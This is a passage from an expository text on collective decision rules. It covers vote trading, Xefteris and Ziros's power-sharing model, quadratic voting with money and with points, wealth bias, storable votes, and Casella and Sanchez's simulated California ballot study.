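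The table makes leaders look more useful than they would be in most committees. Each leader's value was a single random number, so the smaller side had more at stake half the time. If each leader's value were the total of two or three members' values, the 2012 version predicts that bargaining would achieve 96.5% of the highest possible sum, only slightly more than the 95% under majority rule. The experiment also had no ordinary party members who might see their leader sell the decision and keep the money.

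### When policy follows the share of votes

The damage arises partly because a bare majority decides everything. Casella and Macé describe a model by Xefteris and Ziros (2017) of a vote market under power-sharing, where policy moves in proportion to each side's share of the votes. Voters know the distribution of preferences but not each other's individual preferences, and any given voter is equally likely to favor either side. Everyone can then expect to do at least as well with the market as without it, so introducing it is an ex ante Pareto improvement.

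Power-sharing helps because other people's trades don't change a non-trader's average influence, whereas under majority rule they reduce it. In a committee of three with power-sharing, a voter who doesn't trade can expect two thirds of the policy, a third from their own vote and on average another third from the other two votes, whether one person or two people hold them. Under majority rule, that voter wins three quarters of the time if two people hold the other votes, but only half the time if one person holds both.

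This result depends on voters not knowing who is on which side. When Xefteris and Ziros assumed full information in a 2018 paper, only the strongest voter on each side bought votes, and the sum of utilities could be lower than without a market.

Tsakas, Xefteris and Ziros tested both systems in the laboratory. As predicted, the market raised total payoffs under power-sharing and lowered them under majority rule. But the gains were less widespread than predicted, and some participants lost money even over many rounds.

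### Quadratic voting

Voters could also buy votes from the election's organiser rather than from each other. Under quadratic voting, a voter who wants v votes pays κv², where κ (kappa) is a number the organiser chooses. With κ = 1, one vote costs $1, two cost $4 and three cost $9. The organiser then gives each voter a refund equal to the average of what the others paid, so all the money returns to the voters.

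The method works in four steps:

1. Let x be a voter's intensity in dollars. If each extra vote raises the voter's chance of winning by p, an extra vote is worth px.
2. Under the quadratic formula, the cost of a little more voting power is 2κv per vote, which rises as the voter buys more.
3. The voter buys until the two are equal, so v = px/2κ.
4. If p is the same for everyone, votes are proportional to intensities, and the side with the higher total intensity wins.

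If votes had a fixed price, step 3 would fail. A voter who valued one vote at more than its price would want to keep buying, and a voter who valued it at less would buy none.

The theory is about large electorates, but Ann, Alex and Bob can illustrate the arithmetic. Suppose κ is 1 and all three believe that each vote raises their chance of winning by 20 percentage points.

| | Ann | Alex | Bob |
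|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | 12 | 10 | 30 |
| Votes | 1.2 for | 1 for | 3 against |
| Payment | 1.44 | 1.00 | 9.00 |
| Refund | 5.00 | 5.22 | 1.22 |
| Change compared with majority rule | −8.44 | −5.78 | +22.22 |

Bob wins by 3 votes to 2.2, and the sum of utilities rises by 8. But Ann and Alex are worse off than under majority rule, because the refund is not designed to compensate the losers. Quadratic voting therefore picks the outcome with the highest sum, but the change from majority rule is not a Pareto improvement.

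The hardest part to justify is the assumption that p is constant and the same for everyone. Casella and Macé report that Goeree and Zhang (2017) prove it approximately true in large electorates when voters' values follow a normal distribution. Lalley and Weyl (2019) extend the result to other distributions. Voters with extreme preferences no longer buy votes in proportion to their intensity, but there are too few of them to matter much.

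Goeree and Zhang also tested quadratic voting in the laboratory, where it produced significantly higher payoffs than majority rule. After using both, 90% of groups chose quadratic voting. People with moderate preferences bought too many votes and people with extreme preferences bought too few, which suggests that participants focused more on the cost of votes than on their chance of changing the result.

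Outside the laboratory, people might guess p very differently. They could also collude. Bob pays $9 for three votes, but if he got a friend to buy half of them, the two would pay only $2.25 each. Setting κ is difficult too. If votes are expensive, people in a large electorate buy so few that they may vote for reasons other than changing the result. If votes are cheap, some voters will spend large sums, and others may stop seeing the election as fair.

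### Wealth

The intensities in the table are in dollars, which works only as long as a dollar is worth the same to everyone. Eguia and Xefteris (2020) drop this assumption, in work that Casella and Macé summarise. They find that quadratic voting then maximises total willingness to pay, where

willingness to pay = intensity / (utility of an extra dollar).

Suppose the values of 12, 10 and −30 are utilities, and an extra dollar is worth one unit of utility to Bob but only half a unit to Ann and Alex, who are richer. Ann would pay up to $24 to get her way, and Alex up to $20. Together they buy 4.4 votes to Bob's 3, and the proposal passes even though it lowers the sum of utilities by 8. If two voters care equally, the richer one always has more influence. Quadratic voting therefore applies the Kaldor–Hicks test and shares its bias towards people for whom money matters less.

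Changing the cost formula changes how much intensity counts, but it doesn't remove the effect of wealth. With a cubic formula, for example, votes are proportional to the square root of willingness to pay, which is a compromise between counting people and adding up intensities. If a dollar is worth the same to all three, Ann and Alex together have more votes than Bob (6.6 to 5.5 in relative terms), and the proposal passes.

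Some people would object to selling votes even if everyone had the same wealth. The political philosopher Michael Walzer argued in *Spheres of Justice* (1983) that different areas of life should stay separate, so that success in one, such as making money, does not bring power in another. Casella and Macé share this concern. They accept that the rich may always have political influence, but they think deliberately building a voting system on the link between money and power provokes "justified repugnance".

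Casella and Turban do not dispute these objections, but they think it still worth knowing how a vote market would work if everyone were equally rich. Their results suggest that ordinary vote markets would be a poor idea even then, so critics don't need to rely on inequality. Wealth matters more to the argument about quadratic voting, because that method could work well if dollars were worth the same to everyone.

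### A budget of points

Giving every voter the same number of points, usable only for voting, removes the advantage of wealth. Dennis Mueller mentioned such a scheme in 1973, with 1,000 points for each voter to divide among several issues. Voters can then give up influence on one issue to gain it on another without finding anyone to trade with. So even permanent minorities, who have nothing to offer in a vote trade, can use the system.

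Quadratic voting works with points too. If a voter spends y points on an issue, they get √y votes on it. Suppose everyone has one point, can divide it as finely as they like, and believes that every extra vote is equally likely to matter. A voter with intensities x₁, x₂ and so on then casts

x<sub>k</sub> / √(x₁² + x₂² + …)

votes on issue k. This is the equal-spread scale for normalising utilities, so the system maximises the sum of utilities on that scale.

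In the two-issue example, voter 1 casts 0.71 votes for each issue, whether a is 1 or 3. Voter 2 casts 0.45 votes for X, and voter 3 casts 0.89 against it. X and Y both pass by the same margin. With a = 1, the sum of utilities would have been higher if both had failed, but voter 1 cannot show that both issues matter little to them. If the three had paid in dollars of equal value to everyone, voter 1 would have bought fewer votes with a = 1 than with a = 3. Points remove the advantage of wealth, but also information about how much one voter cares compared with another.

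A simpler system, which Casella calls storable votes, gives each voter as many votes as there are issues and lets them cast more than one on the same issue. In the example, each voter has two votes. Voter 2 would put both on Y and voter 3 both on X. If voter 1 casts one vote on each, both issues fail by 2 to 1, as they do after the vote trade.

| System | Result if a = 1 | Result if a = 3 |
|---|---|---|
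| Quadratic voting with money | Both fail | Both pass |
| Quadratic voting with points | Both pass | Both pass |
| Storable votes | Both fail | Both fail |
| Highest sum of utilities | Both fail | Both pass |

The entry for storable votes depends on voter 1's tactics. Voter 1 could put both votes on X and force a tie, which a coin toss would settle. The best use of a vote depends on what others do, so storable votes can't guarantee the highest sum of utilities.

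In a large electorate, though, bonus votes should help on average. Casella and Gelman (2008) consider a version in which everyone has an ordinary vote on each proposal plus one bonus vote to use on any of them. They find that voters have higher expected utility than under majority rule whenever there is more than one proposal, whatever the distribution of intensities and the weight of the bonus vote. Voters use the bonus on the proposal they care about most, which makes them more likely to win there and less likely to win where they have less at stake. Casella and Gelman prove this assuming that neither side of a proposal has an advantage in numbers or intensity on average, and that no proposal tends to matter more than another. Without this symmetry, Casella and Macé say, the answer depends on voters' preferences.

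Logrolling can also happen under points systems. Suppose two voters agree on two issues, but each cares about a different one. Under quadratic voting, each would spend 4 points to get 2 votes on their favourite issue. If they instead agree that each will spend 1 point on each issue, they still have 2 votes between them on each, and each voter saves 2 points to use elsewhere. Casella and Macé know of no precise analysis of how such deals would affect the result.

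### A test on California's ballot

To see how these systems might work with real preferences, Casella and Sanchez conducted an online survey of about 600 Californians on four propositions being prepared for the state's 2016 ballot. Respondents gave their opinions and divided 100 points among the propositions according to importance. One group then voted with storable votes. Each person in it had four ordinary votes and one bonus vote of the same weight.

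The other group used a simplified version of quadratic voting. Each member could vote on all four propositions with a weight of 1 each, on three with a weight of 1.2 each, on two with 1.5 each, or on one with 2. These are close to the weights of 1, 1.15, 1.41 and 2 that a quadratic formula would give people who spread 4 points evenly over the propositions they chose.

Casella and Sanchez resampled the answers to simulate 10,000 elections under each system. In 30% to 40% of the simulations, the minority won at least one proposition. They then calculated how much of the possible gain each system achieved over deciding at random. The new systems captured 80% to 99% of it, depending on the details of the simulation, and majority rule captured 72% to 95%. Both new systems consistently did better than majority rule.

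Casella and Sanchez also used the importance points to measure utility. Since everyone had the same 100 points, the survey can test whether the systems respond to each voter's priorities, but not whether they help the people with the most at stake. It covers only four propositions in one state, and respondents could not make deals with each other.

Quadratic voting produced more minority victories than storable votes and captured more of the possible gain. But when majority rule was already close to the best result, many of those extra victories lowered the sum of utilities. Storable votes were easier to understand and less likely to overturn a majority when there was little to gain, though their performance depended more on how people used the bonus vote. Casella and Macé leave open whether improvements of this size justify replacing majority rule, which voters already understand and accept.
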